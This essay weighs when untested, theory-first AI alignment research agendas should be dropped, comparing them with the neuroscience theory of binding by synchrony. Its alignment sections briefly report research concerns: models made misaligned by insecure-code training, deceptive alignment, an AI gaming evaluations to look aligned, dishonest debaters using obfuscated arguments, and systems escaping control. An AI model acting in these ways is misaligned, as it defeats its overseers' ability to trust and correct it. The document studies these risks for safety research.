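# When should an alignment research agenda without empirical tests be abandoned?

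## What is a theory-first alignment agenda, and what would it mean to abandon one?

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Much of it concerns systems that do not exist yet, especially superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every kind of thinking. Researchers usually organise their work into agendas, which are sets of problems, assumptions and methods that a group works on over several years. A theory-first agenda develops concepts and proofs before it has predictions that anyone can check on a real system. Its researchers and funders eventually have to decide whether to continue without most of the evidence that settles such decisions elsewhere in science.

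Theory-first alignment agendas lack an empirical test, meaning an observation or experiment whose result could count against their central claims. This definition excludes demonstrations that were bound to succeed.

Some claims in alignment are easy to test on today's models. One example is the claim that training a language model to write insecure code will make it behave badly in matters unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues trained models this way in 2025 and found that they became notably misaligned. If the models had behaved as before, this would have been evidence against the claim. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) lists the experiment as an example of empirical alignment research.

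Debate is a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and the winner gets the reward. Its proponents hope that honesty is the winning strategy even when both debaters are far cleverer than the judge. Nobody can check this directly, because nobody has two such debaters. People can keep a debate going for hours, but Geoffrey Irving, who helped devise the method and was later chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2026 that current models become less accurate after a few turns of arguing back and forth.

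Carlsmith calls research "conceptual" when people can judge it neither by experiment nor by the formal checks that mathematicians use, and so have to rely on thinking and arguing. Einstein's relativity is not conceptual in this sense, because physicists could check both its mathematics and its predictions. Theory-first alignment agendas only partly fit the definition. Many of them produce proofs that others can check, but a correct proof establishes only that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, not that a real neural network satisfies them. Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving co-founded in 2026 to work on alignment theory and related experiments, aims to prove guarantees under assumptions about how training goes, not for neural networks as such. It holds that an experiment could add to the confidence that a formal proof provides.

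### Four reasons for having no tests

That an agenda has no tests is less informative than why it has none.

An agenda may lack empirical tests because the systems it concerns do not exist yet. Its researchers should then look for substitutes, and Irving names three: studying the most advanced models available, designing a small experiment that reproduces one obstacle expected later, and reasoning about a mathematical model of the future system. Any of these can mislead, but a group that has tried them and can explain why they fall short is in a better position than one that waits. This reason for lacking tests also weakens over time. Carlsmith notes that more capable models have given researchers ways to test ideas about deceptive alignment (a system behaving well in training for the wrong reasons) that were once purely theoretical. A group that relies on this reason should therefore recheck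 it with each new generation of models.

In other cases the systems exist but the instruments for testing the theory do not. Anyone with access to a large language model can count how many mathematics problems it solves, but Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that there seems to be no hope of predicting that count from the model's internal workings any time soon. More capable models will not help, because somebody has to develop a method for making such predictions. Until then, progress on that method is the fairest measure of the agenda. Particle physics offers a parallel, which Fischer (2026) discusses in *Scientific Promise*, a survey of how philosophers think about which research is worth pursuing. Physicists have looked for new fundamental particles since they found the Higgs boson in 2012, without conclusive results. Fischer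 does not think this poor record is enough to refuse them a new collider, because nobody knows whether they would still find nothing at energies that present machines cannot reach.

An agenda can also be untestable because its questions are too vague. When the interviewer asked Irving whether a dangerous model would be playing a role or acting from some deeper motive, he answered that he did not know what the distinction meant, though he would try to find out. No model or instrument can settle such a question until someone makes it more precise. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) has made this kind of clarification its programme, and its founders point to cryptography, where researchers turned vague ideas into exact definitions and then into working mechanisms. A young agenda deserves time to do this. If its central terms are still as vague after years of work, that counts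 against the agenda, whereas the absence of superintelligence does not.

Finally, there may be a possible test that nobody has run. For example, Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 with future AI systems in mind, but people can debate too. Irving hired Beth Barnes at OpenAI, and she had human debaters argue about physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. She found and fixed flaws in the procedure until she reached one she could not fix. A dishonest debater could make an argument so long and tangled that neither side knew where the error was. The honest debater could say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest one could reply that an opponent who really knew of a mistake would point to it. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. Irving says it still has no good solution and may well affect other methods in which AI systems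 help supervise AI systems. When such a test is available and cheap, researchers should run it before arguing further about the agenda's merits, and a funder may fairly ask why a group has not run it.

Several of these reasons often apply to the same agenda, and its researchers will be tempted to cite the most respectable one. For example, they will be more comfortable telling a funder that the systems do not exist than admitting that they have not worked out what they mean.

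### Abandon, reshape, keep

Abandoning an agenda means stopping the work. Reshaping it means keeping the goal but changing the claims or the methods, and keeping it means continuing as before. After Barnes's experiments, a researcher who worked on debate could have dropped it, looked for new rules that get round obfuscated arguments, or kept developing the old rules in the hope that stronger debaters would find the hidden errors. Organisations rarely fit neatly into one of these categories. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turned from theory towards policy without ending all of its research, and ARC has tied its theory to a technical claim that could turn out false.

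Fischer separates two judgements that could each lead a group to stop. The work may not be worth the resources it takes, or it may be worth them and still be a worse use of the same people than something else they could do. The second possibility makes "this might still work" a weak defence when good alternatives exist. Both judgements concern future work, so what an agenda has achieved so far matters as a clue to what more work would bring.

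### Working on an idea without believing it

The philosopher Larry Laudan argued in 1977 that scientists can accept a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, or pursue it, which means working on it, and that these are different attitudes. In *Rationally warranted promise*, Duerr and Fischer (2025) borrow the philosopher Peter Achinstein's description of pursuit, which covers stating an idea precisely, connecting it with neighbouring hypotheses, applying it to new problems, and working out its consequences and testing them. Achinstein deliberately leaves out believing the idea, or even thinking it probable. For most of the nineteenth century, for example, many chemists worked on developing John Dalton's atomic theory while declining to accept it, as Laurie Anne Whitt recounts in *Theory Pursuit*. Christiano takes a similar attitude to his own work. He puts the chance that ARC achieves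 its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and he has gone back to lead it.

Given this distinction, a lack of proof that an agenda's claims are true is no reason to abandon it, since every new theory starts out with less support than its established rivals. Plausibility is no reason to keep it either, because some well-confirmed theories, as the philosopher Ernan McMullin observed, have very little research left in them. Duerr and Fischer propose treating pursuit as an investment. They would estimate how valuable the possible results are, how likely the work is to reach them and what resources it will take, then compare the agenda with other uses of the same resources.

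But nobody knows these quantities for a new theory. Paul Feyerabend complained that people who want a guarantee before they start can get it only from the research they are hesitating to begin. Fischer thinks that even at this stage, a close analogy with something well understood can count in a theory's favour, and so can a definite programme of next steps. But he admits that these signs are too abstract to help a scientist choose between several projects.

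A researcher and a funder may agree about an agenda's prospects and still rightly make different decisions about it. Philosophers distinguish what is worth pursuing for a whole research community from what is worth pursuing for one person, who has particular skills and only one career. A community can consistently back rival theories at the same time, and so can a funder. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, did something like this in 2026. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and on the need for computing power. The money covers a portfolio of research bets, and Resolution says all of them could fail. The announced conditions concern the organisation's capacity to spend the money well, and none of them is a research result. A mathematician working within that portfolio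 has to decide whether to spend the next few years on one particular bet. Irving thinks individuals tend to get this decision wrong. He says many safety researchers at AI companies believe they must stay with an agenda because nobody else is pursuing it, when colleagues would probably take over some of the work if they left.

### The case for theory first, and the case against

The main argument for theory is that some failures may appear only in systems too capable to experiment on safely. Good behaviour in one setting does not always carry over to another. Around 2022, Irving worked at DeepMind on Sparrow, a model that answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. After the team trained it on poetry, it still avoided racism in its factual answers but readily wrote racist poems. This did little harm, because people could read the poems and retrain the model.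 With a system able to escape human control, developers might not get a second attempt. Experiments on such a system might also mislead them. Christiano points out that an AI that simply wanted to be widely deployed would do whatever made it look aligned in every evaluation. RESI argues more generally that testing can find failures but cannot establish that whole classes of failure are absent.

Christiano also guesses that there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down, meaning that developers could no longer get competitive work from a system without it taking over, before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If that happened, a slowdown would probably provide months or years rather than decades, and emergencies would take up much of that time, so he concludes that some of the thinking has to happen beforehand.

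Irving and Christiano hold this position for different reasons. Irving expects a sharp change around human-level ability, so data from today's models would be of little use for predicting what happens beyond it. Christiano expects the remaining changes to be, if anything, smaller than those of the past ten years. He favours theory because he doubts that researchers would learn how to replace current methods by watching them fail at a larger scale. An experiment showing that behaviour changes smoothly as models grow would therefore weaken Irving's argument considerably but barely affect Christiano's.

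Critics of theory-first work worry that without feedback an error can go unnoticed for years. *Alignment needs empirical evidence* (2022) appeals to the history of science, in which theory seems to advance only with a large base of evidence and constant exchange with practice. Carlsmith worries about judgement in fields such as philosophy and futurism, where people can only argue. Disagreement in these fields is widespread and persistent, so a bad idea may go unchecked. *Is theory good or bad for AI safety?* grants that a proper understanding of AI needs more theory, but less charitably describes a number of projects as at best a thin excuse for scientists to get AI money for their hobbyhorses.

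The record so far gives the critics some support. Resolution, which has strong reason to favor theory, acknowledges that no existing nonprofit working on it has yet affected how deep learning works at the frontier. Barnes's experiments also revealed the problem of obfuscated arguments, which debate theorists now take very seriously, before there was a theoretical account of it. But companies may neglect theory for reasons that have little to do with its value. According to Reed's summary of the interview with Irving, they neglect it because empirical tinkering has repeatedly worked for them. That tinkering has worked on systems that people can still supervise, and theorists expect such supervision to stop being possible.

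Even if the case for theory is right, it is a reason to do some theoretical work, not a reason to keep any particular agenda. Christiano himself thinks that the large majority of alignment work should go into building scientific understanding, with only a little effort for fundamentally new methods. A group that defends its own programme by saying that experiments on superintelligence are impossible has explained why somebody should do theory, but it still has to explain why its particular theory is worth pursuing.

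### Why theories of the brain are a useful comparison

Few untested alignment agendas are old enough for anyone to know how they turned out, but two theories in neuroscience, an older field, faced the same difficulty with opposite results. Binding by synchrony, the theory that neurons coding for features of one object fire at the same moments, persisted after tests went against it. The cell assembly, Donald Hebb's term for a group of neurons that become connected by repeatedly being active together and so act as a unit, waited decades for tools that could test it. A rule strict enough to end the synchrony theory on time might also have ended Hebb's, and any advice to alignment researchers has to account for both cases. The main difference is that alignment has a deadline. A theory of the brain can wait for better tools, while Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within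 two or three years. The philosopher Jamie Shaw calls research "urgent" when practical or moral needs set its timetable and "luxury" when they do not. Fischer objects that even luxury science cannot wait forever, because researchers leave projects that yield nothing, and the results may then never come. But delay does far more harm when the answer has to arrive before the system it concerns. A deadline is a reason to drop slow agendas early, since a proof that comes too late cannot help. It also makes dropping them riskier, because the field may have no time to restart an abandoned theory that it turns out to need.

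## What did the synchrony theory of binding predict, and what did experiments find?

Binding by synchrony began as pure theory. Christoph von der Malsburg, a neural network theorist, set it out in an internal institute report in 1981, and by the end of the decade recordings from cats' brains seemed to support it. From then on, its supporters had a prediction that laboratories could test with equipment they already owned, which most theory-first alignment agendas lack. Several laboratories tested it over the next fifteen years, and the most direct tests went against the theory.

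### Two objects at once

In the brain's visual areas, some neurons respond to colour and others to shape or movement. Many respond to their feature anywhere in a large part of the scene. The binding problem is how the brain marks which of these separately processed features belong to the same object. The problem doesn't arise when only one object is in view, because every feature belongs to it.

Frank Rosenblatt devised a minimal example of the binding problem in 1961, which von der Malsburg retells in *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function* (1995). In the example, four neurons respond to a visual scene. One fires when there is a triangle anywhere in view, and another when there is a square. The third fires for any object in the upper half of the scene, and the fourth for any object in the lower half. A fifth neuron is meant to report a square in the upper half, and fires whenever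 the "square" and "upper" neurons are both active. This works if the square is alone. But if there is a triangle in the upper half and a square in the lower half, all four neurons fire, and the fifth wrongly reports a square in the upper half. Swapping the two shapes would leave the same four neurons active, so their activity doesn't show which shape is where.

When people have too little time to look, they can register colours and shapes correctly but combine them wrongly. Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt briefly showed volunteers two digits with a few coloured letters between them, and asked for the digits first and then the letters. After seeing a blue T and a brown R, volunteers sometimes reported a brown T. In *Solving the binding problem* (2023), the neuroscientist Pieter Roelfsema describes a similar error by the image generator DALL·E 2, which produced a red zebra and a blue giraffe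 when he asked for a blue zebra and a red giraffe.

The brain has some neurons that respond only to a particular combination of features, such as red vertical lines. But it can't solve the binding problem by having a separate neuron for every combination, because there are far more possible combinations than neurons. People can also pick out the parts of an object they have never seen before, when no neuron could already be dedicated to that object's combination of features.

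### Timing as a label

*From Simple Receptors to Complex Multimodal Percepts*, a review of theories of binding, credits Charles Legéndy, Peter Milner and von der Malsburg with independently arriving at a different solution. Milner proposed in 1974 that cells signal which of them belong together by separating their firing in time. Von der Malsburg developed the same idea into a general theory of brain function.

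In his version, each neuron carries two signals. How fast it fires shows how well the scene matches its preferred feature, and exactly when it fires shows which object the feature belongs to. In Rosenblatt's scene, the "triangle" and "upper" neurons would fire together, and the "square" and "lower" neurons would fire together at other moments. The fifth neuron would have to be a coincidence detector, a cell that fires only when its inputs arrive within a few milliseconds of each other. Its "square" and "upper" inputs now arrive at different times, so it does not fire and the false report disappears. When the scene changes, the neurons can regroup by changing their timing, without new cells or connections.

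Wolf Singer and his colleagues later added oscillations to the theory. *Neural synchrony in cortical networks* recounts their proposal that scattered groups of neurons synchronize by locking their gamma oscillations together. Gamma oscillations are brain activity that repeats roughly 30 to 80 times a second. Neurons representing two objects could share this rhythm if each object's neurons fired at a different point in the cycle.

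A rhythm of 40 cycles a second has cycles of 25 milliseconds. If neurons count as synchronous when they fire within 5 to 10 milliseconds of each other, each cycle has room for only a few separate groups, and so for only a few objects. Von der Malsburg knew that timing could carry little information. He suggested that the brain might use it as a temporary solution for unfamiliar scenes and build faster, specialised circuits for groupings that proved useful.

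The theory made three testable predictions. Two neurons should synchronise more when they respond to parts of one object than when they respond to different objects, even if each neuron's own part of the scene looks the same in both cases. The synchrony should extend as far across the brain as the neurons that respond to a single object. And neurons that receive spikes (the brief electrical pulses that neurons send) should respond differently when the spikes arrive together.

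### One long bar against two short ones

In 1989 Charles Gray, Singer and colleagues published the recordings that made the theory famous. They placed electrodes in anaesthetised cats' primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. Each V1 neuron responds only to a small patch of the scene, called its receptive field. The team moved bars of light across the cats' view and compared sites about 7 millimetres apart, whose receptive fields did not overlap. Activity at two such sites was most strongly correlated when one long bar crossed both receptive fields, less so when two separate bars moved in the same direction, and least when they moved in opposite directions.

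This looked like strong support for the theory because a neuron with a small receptive field receives much the same stimulus whether a long bar or a short one passes. The long bar differed from the matching pair mainly in being one object, which was the difference the theory predicted would matter. Singer still interprets the evidence this way in *Recurrent dynamics in the cerebral cortex* (2021), where he reports that neurons synchronise for continuous contours, aligned segments and contours that move together. Gestalt psychologists had identified these cues as making people see separate pieces as one thing. Singer also writes that when two overlapping contours move in different directions, the neurons split into two groups, and those within each group synchronise with each other.

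However, Shadlen and Movshon (1999) described a weakness in the bar experiment in *Synchrony Unbound*, a critical review of the whole theory. Earlier recordings had shown that correlations between V1 neurons fall off with distance, presumably because distant neurons share fewer connections. A long bar also excites the neurons between the two recording sites. If these neurons connect to both sites, they will make the sites' firing more similar whether or not the brain uses synchrony for binding. Bars moving in opposite directions may simply have produced responses with different time courses. The 1989 paper also reported the striking comparison for only two cases out of a much larger number of recordings.

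The experiment was a real test of the theory, since Gray and colleagues might have found no difference between the bars, which would have counted against it. But ordinary wiring would have produced the same result, so the finding gave little reason to prefer the theory to that explanation.

Other critics suspected that the anaesthetic had produced the synchrony. Supporters answered this well with recordings from awake animals. Gray and Prisco (1997) found synchronous oscillations in alert cats too, and concluded that anaesthesia did not cause them. Andreas Kreiter and Singer found correlated firing in awake macaques, and the correlation was again stronger for one bar than for two bars of different orientations.

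Linking synchrony to perception was harder, because most of these animals had no task that would reveal how they grouped the bars. Pascal Fries, Singer and colleagues tried to test the link with binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different picture and only one is perceived at a time. In cats with a squint, neurons driven by the dominant eye synchronised more strongly. However, the team had determined which eye was dominant in separate sessions under different viewing conditions, so Shadlen and Movshon treated the link to perception as a conjecture. Findings of this type also have a simpler explanation. Attention makes neurons fire faster, and Roelfsema points out that gamma activity tends to rise with firing rate, so extra gamma may be a by-product of faster firing.

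Von der Malsburg was more careful than some of his followers on this point. He wrote in 1995 that the evidence so far was compatible with binding by timing, and that researchers would need to measure neural activity and perception at the same time.

### Marking a group is different from finding it

Shadlen and Movshon objected mainly to the idea itself, arguing that synchrony could at most signal which features belong together and that the theory did not explain how the brain works this out.

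Their example is a pile of overlapping arrows in which the edge of one arrow lines up with the edge of another of the same colour. Each V1 neuron responds to only a small patch of the scene, and the information in those patches favours grouping the two edges, even though they belong to different arrows. Grouping them correctly requires information about which surface lies in front of which, and perhaps about what arrows look like, which V1 does not have. Some higher area would therefore have to solve the problem before the V1 neurons could synchronise correctly, and it is unclear what the brain would gain by sending the answer back down. One possible gain is that feedback might label an arrow's individual edges, since a high-level neuron can recognise the arrow without specifying each of them. But the known feedback connections look much too coarse to pick out particular V1 neurons.

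Singer's later account offers a partial answer. If neurons tuned to features that often occur together in nature tend to synchronise, then some grouping happens without top-down control. But grouping the arrows according to those regularities would give the wrong result, and people still see them correctly.

The critics also asked which neurons would detect the synchrony. If a special cell fires whenever a particular set of inputs coincides, the brain needs one such cell for each set worth detecting, which brings back the neuron-per-combination scheme the theory was meant to replace.

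A third difficulty was chance. Shadlen and Movshon first imagined a neuron with ten inputs, each firing ten times a second at random. It receives 100 spikes a second in total, or on average half a spike in any 5 milliseconds. The probability that three or more further spikes follow a given spike within that window is

1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5²/2) ≈ 0.014

A cell that fires when four inputs arrive within 5 milliseconds would therefore fire by chance only about once a second, so its spikes would be informative. But real cortical neurons have thousands of inputs, and the critics estimated that each receives several hundred excitatory spikes for every spike it sends. If a neuron receives 300 spikes for each one it sends, and sends ten a second, about 15 would arrive in any 5 milliseconds by chance. A window of a millisecond or less would make chance coincidences rarer, but Shadlen and Movshon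 knew of no evidence that cortical cells can respond selectively at that precision, and the reported synchrony was usually spread over 10 to 20 milliseconds.

The first objection limits what synchrony would explain but doesn't refute it, because a theory of how the brain labels groups could be true even if another theory had to explain how the brain finds them. The calculation about chance is more damaging, since a label that no neuron can detect is useless, but that calculation depends on estimates of how cortical cells add up their inputs. Shadlen and Movshon judged the theory "inadequate in conception and impoverished in support", but granted that its defenders could say the right experiment had not been done, and went on to design one.

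### Monkeys that had to trace a curve

In their design, a monkey looks at a spot while several overlapping arrows appear, and one end of one arrow is briefly cued. The monkey has to shift its gaze to the other end of the same arrow, which it can do only by grouping the arrow's parts. The experimenter records from two neurons whose receptive fields lie either on the same arrow or on different ones. The theory predicts more synchrony when both lie on the same arrow. It also predicts that when the monkey makes an error, synchrony will follow the mistaken grouping.

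Victor Lamme and Henk Spekreijse had already come close to this in 1998. Their monkeys judged displays in which a figure differed from its background only in the orientation of small line segments. The team kept the stimulus inside the receptive fields constant and found no difference in correlation between pairs of recording sites within one region and pairs that straddled figure and background. Shadlen and Movshon called this perhaps the most direct test so far, though the peaks in the data were so broad that they might not have reflected precise spike timing.

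Roelfsema, Lamme and Spekreijse then ran a test closer to the arrow design, in *Synchrony and covariation of firing rates in the primary visual cortex* (2004). Roelfsema had worked with Singer in the 1990s on evidence for the synchrony theory, though he has since come to advocate its main rival.

The monkeys saw two curves. The target ran from the point they were looking at to a red circle, and the other curve was a distractor. To earn a reward, a monkey had to trace the target mentally and then move its eyes to the circle. This required the monkey to group the pieces of the target and keep them apart from the distractor. The researchers recorded from V1 neurons with receptive fields at various places along both curves. For each pair of neurons, they calculated a cross-correlation, which shows how likely one neuron is to fire at each interval before or after the other. If two neurons synchronise,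 the cross-correlation has a peak at zero, and a narrow peak means precise timing.

The neurons showed no gamma synchrony, only some looser coordination with peaks about 100 milliseconds wide. That is four cycles of a 40 Hz rhythm, far too broad for the millisecond code the theory required. The correlation coefficients were around 0.01, where 1 is perfect agreement. One of the three monkeys had no synchrony at all. In the other two, its strength was about the same whether the two receptive fields lay on the same curve or on different curves. The team could also construct displays in which grouping was accompanied by less synchrony.

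This is much worse for the theory than a weak effect would have been. If the brain bound contours by synchrony, a monkey without synchrony should not be able to do the task, and a display that strengthens grouping should not weaken synchrony. The neurons' firing rates did carry the information about grouping that synchrony lacked. The rates of two neurons rose and fell together from trial to trial, mostly because the monkey's attention varied, and this correlation was strongest when both neurons responded to the same object.

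A defender could still say that binding by synchrony happens outside V1. Palanca and DeAngelis (2005), in *Does neuronal synchrony underlie visual feature grouping?*, looked for it in area MT, a later visual area whose neurons respond to movement. They thought earlier studies had relied too much on pairs of neurons whose receptive fields overlapped or lay along one line, which are the pairs most likely to share connections, so they sampled a wider range of pairs. They also used objects partly hidden behind others, which let them change which features belonged together without changing the image near the receptive fields.

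Grouping made little difference to the synchrony of spikes. Gamma synchrony in field potentials, which are slow voltage changes that reflect the combined activity of many nearby neurons, could be significantly stronger when the features belonged to one object. This gave the theory some support, but the change was small compared with the differences between recording sites, so the level of synchrony could not reliably indicate to a neuron receiving these signals whether the features belonged together. The effect also shrank when the researchers used occlusion to remove differences in the image close to the receptive fields, so at least some of it probably came from those differences rather than from grouping. Palanca and DeAngelis concluded that synchrony is not a general mechanism of visual binding, which leaves open a role in special cases.

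### How far synchrony reaches

Even perfect synchrony between neighbouring neurons would not bind a large object. According to Roelfsema, gamma synchrony disappears between neurons more than a few millimetres apart. When a person looks at a picture of a giraffe, the V1 neurons that respond to its head and its legs can be centimetres apart, depending on the picture's size and where the person is looking.

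The sites in the 1989 experiment were about 7 millimetres apart, so long-range synchrony did sometimes occur in cats. But Peter König, Singer and colleagues found in 1995 that widely separated neurons very rarely synchronised unless they were also oscillating, and laboratories disagreed about how common oscillation was. Singer's group and a few others saw it in about half their recordings, while most others saw it at 2–5% of sites. Nobody had explained the difference by 1999. If the lower figures are right, the brain would be relying on occasional oscillation for binding, which it does all the time. Some researchers turned to slower rhythms, which can link neurons farther apart. But the loose coordination in the curve-tracing monkeys was slower than gamma, and it did not distinguish one curve from the other.

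Delays are another obstacle, because features of one object are often processed in different areas. *A new approach to solving the feature-binding problem in primate vision* (2018) puts typical delays along the brain's nerve fibres at several milliseconds. Xiaoxuan Jia and colleagues recorded spikes in V1 and in the layer of the next area, V2, that receives V1's output. They found only weak synchrony, with V2 spikes coming about 3 milliseconds after those in V1. One such delay might be tolerable, but if each further stage added as much, neurons three stages on would lag by 9 milliseconds. That is more than a third of the period of a 40-cycle-per-second rhythm, and the neurons could end up in step with those for some other object.

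The theory also requires receiving neurons to respond more strongly to spikes that arrive together, and Mark Histed and John Maunsell tested this in mice. They activated V1 directly using optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons respond to light. A strong 3-millisecond pulse made the neurons fire in one tight burst, while a weak 100-millisecond pulse produced the same number of spikes, but spread out. The mice had to report whether they noticed anything, and they did equally well with both pulses. Flickering the light at gamma frequencies did not help them either. The experiment removes a premise that supporters had treated as close to a fact about nerve cells, but it does not rule out timing effects elsewhere, because light activates neurons less selectively than a picture does and noticing a pulse is a simpler task than separating two objects.

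### Binding by firing rate

In the main rival account, neurons that respond to features of the same object raise their firing rates together, which marks those features as belonging together without a special code. In psychological terms, the brain binds an object by paying attention to it. Treisman had already proposed that attention binds features, mainly by selecting a place in the scene. Roelfsema's version applies to whole objects, including overlapping ones.

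It works in two phases. When an image appears, signals first travel from V1 to higher areas, and neurons respond according to the features they prefer. At this stage attended and unattended objects produce similar activity. Then signals flow back from higher areas and sideways between neighbours, and the neurons responding to one object start to fire faster than the rest. This increase spreads through the object according to the Gestalt cues, passing between parts that connect, line up or share a colour.

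The curve-tracing task shows this process. V1 neurons responding to the target curve fire faster than those responding to the distractor, and the increase appears first near the start of the curve and later farther along. People likewise take longer to trace longer curves. In an experiment by Danique Jeurissen and colleagues, people judged whether two marks lay on the same object in a line drawing. They were slower when the marks were farther apart and where the object was narrow. A model in which the increase spreads in steps as wide as the object allows predicted their reaction times across pictures with a correlation of 0.76. This account begins to meet Shadlen and Movshon's demand of the synchrony theory, because it describes how the brain might work out which parts belong together as well as how it marks them.

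The synchrony theory would also allow the brain to bind several objects at once, each with its own timing, whereas the firing-rate theory allows only one, because a feature's firing rate is either raised or not. Roos Houtkamp and Roelfsema gave volunteers several curves to trace and found that the volunteers grouped only one at a time, as the firing-rate theory predicts.

One obvious objection to this account is that neurons also fire faster for other reasons. A bright, high-contrast line drives V1 harder than a faint one, so a receiving neuron might respond to contrast as though it were grouping. Roelfsema answers that attention strongly affects some V1 neurons and barely affects others. The second group's activity indicates contrast, and comparing the two groups separates the signals. Researchers have extracted both signals from V1 recordings, though that does not prove that the brain makes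 the same comparison.

Lisa Kirchberger and colleagues tested whether V1 activity plays a causal role by silencing V1 in mice. When they silenced it almost as soon as a picture appeared, the mice behaved as if they were largely blind. When they waited until the first wave of activity had passed up through the visual system, the mice could still detect a striped patch on a plain grey background but could no longer separate a textured figure from a textured background. Separating figure from ground therefore depends on the later phase of V1 activity, when the firing-rate increase appears. But silencing V1 removes both the number and the timing of its late spikes, so this experiment alone cannot decide between the theories. The stronger evidence for the firing-rate account comes from the curve-tracing experiments in monkeys, where firing rates changed with the grouping but synchrony did not.

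## Why did the synchrony theory outlast the evidence against it?

Research on gamma synchrony continued after the negative tests in monkeys, but much of it was no longer about binding. Some researchers proposed a new function for the rhythm, others kept the original claim but changed what would count as evidence for it, and at least one prominent contributor abandoned the claim. The best-known successor to binding by synchrony kept the mechanism but changed the problem it was supposed to solve, which is nearly the reverse of reshaping an agenda.

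### From binding to communication

Pascal Fries, who had worked with Singer on the rivalry experiment in cats, proposed "communication through coherence" in 2005. Coherence measures how consistently two rhythmic signals keep the same timing relative to each other. Neurons in an oscillating group are easier to excite at some points in the cycle than at others. In a rhythm of 50 cycles a second, spikes that arrive at a good moment have a strong effect, while those arriving 10 milliseconds later meet inhibition. Two areas with matching rhythms could therefore exchange signals effectively, and the brain could reroute signals by shifting their timing, without changing any connections.

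Fries's *Rhythms for Cognition* (2015) applies this to attention. When two stimuli compete for the same neurons in a higher area, the group of neurons representing the attended stimulus has stronger and faster gamma synchrony, which gives its spikes the advantage. Fries kept the premise that synchronised spikes have more effect on the neurons that receive them, but dropped the claim that synchrony marks which features belong to one object. His hypothesis predicted that attention would raise coherence between visual areas, and *More Gamma More Predictions* (Vinck and Bosman, 2016) reports that several research groups have found this.

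He also revised the hypothesis to deal with delays. Han, Shapley and Xing (2021), in *Gamma rhythms in the visual cortex*, explain that the first version relied on the two areas being in phase, while the 2015 version lets the receiving area follow the sender after a delay, so a lag of a few milliseconds between V1 and V2 no longer counts against it. Roelfsema still thinks delays would make the scheme fail when areas are far apart or when signals travel between them by several routes.

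He also discusses an experiment by Siegel and colleagues that seems to support Fries. Monkeys held two items in memory while the team decoded the items from activity in the prefrontal cortex. Decoding was about 7% better at the best point of the gamma cycle than at the worst. But accuracy stayed above 90% of its maximum throughout the cycle, and a scheme that depends on timing should have produced a much larger difference.

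Han and colleagues judged in 2021 that more studies supported communication through coherence than opposed it. Most of that support is correlational, however, and *Attentional selection and communication through coherence* acknowledges that definitive causal evidence is still lacking. In December 2021 Marius Schneider, Martin Vinck and colleagues published a mechanism in which communication causes coherence, rather than the reverse. The Max Planck Society's *Coherence turned upside down* presents this as overturning an established theory. In their account, when neurons in one area fire rhythmically, they send input to their neighbours and to neurons in another area. Field potentials largely reflect such inputs, so recordings from the two areas will share a rhythm simply because one is sending signals to the other.

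According to the abstract of a talk on this work at Neuromatch, an online neuroscience conference, coherence should then depend on the power of the sender's oscillation, how closely the sender's spikes follow that oscillation, and how strongly the areas connect. Changes in power were enough to explain changes in coherence between frontal and parietal cortex during movement and memory. Dowdall, Schneider and Vinck extended the argument to attention in *Attentional modulation of inter-areal coherence explained by frequency shifts* (2023). Attention shifts the peak frequency of gamma in V1, and in their simulations the sender's peak frequency largely determined how much coherence changed.

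These results don't refute Fries, because coherence produced by communication might still help later signals get through. But they make coherence between communicating areas much weaker evidence for the theory. *Enhanced behavioral performance through interareal gamma and beta synchronization* links synchronisation between areas to better performance, and *Evaluating oscillatory mechanisms underlying flexible neural communication in the human brain* finds that estimates of communication between human brain areas rise and fall with coherence in several frequency bands. Both findings could arise whether coherence causes communication or results from it. A decisive experiment would change the timing of spikes without changing their number. Histed and Maunsell did roughly this in mouse V1 and found that timing made no difference.

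### Gamma as a sign of predictability

Vinck and Bosman kept the idea that synchrony reflects relations between parts of a scene, but proposed that the relation is predictability rather than membership of the same object. They proposed that gamma in a small patch of V1 is strong when the surroundings accurately predict what the patch receives. Two separate patches should synchronise to the extent that each predicts the other's input. Unlike in the binding account, two objects with the same regular texture could produce synchrony between them, and one object with an irregular surface might produce very little.

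The proposal explains several findings that were problems for the binding theory. Alwin Gieselmann and Alexander Thiele showed awake monkeys striped patterns of different sizes. Neurons fired vigorously but irregularly when a pattern covered only their receptive fields, and a strong gamma rhythm appeared when it extended well beyond them. Altering a small ring within a large pattern roughly halved gamma power. In another experiment, adding visual noise to a pattern weakened gamma without changing firing rates. Natural scenes also contain regularities, and Brunet and colleagues found gamma for all 64 scenes they showed to monkeys. It was especially strong for large, uniform objects.

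Vinck and Bosman also predicted that gamma would generally be weaker where receptive fields are larger, as they are in higher visual areas, and that it would help neurons send sparser spikes that carry more information. They cite existing evidence for the first prediction. The second matters more because it concerns what the brain would gain from the rhythm.

Later evidence on uniform patterns doesn't settle that question. Shirhatti, Ravishankar and Ray (2022), in *Gamma oscillations in primate primary visual cortex are severely attenuated*, introduced small breaks in the spacing, orientation, phase or contrast of striped patterns. Gamma power fell drastically in two monkeys, while spiking changed only modestly. A break makes the surroundings less predictive, so Vinck and Bosman would expect less gamma. But the experimenters suggested that gamma may be a resonance, in which case uniform input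 would make the circuit oscillate whether or not the brain uses the oscillation.

### Singer's defence

In *Cortical Dynamics*, Singer still includes binding, but as part of a longer list of computations that oscillations and synchrony may support. The list also includes attention, routing signals, learning, comparing sensory evidence with stored knowledge, and forming temporary networks. Evidence for one of these need not support another, so the longer list makes a general case for oscillations easier to maintain but does not strengthen the case for binding.

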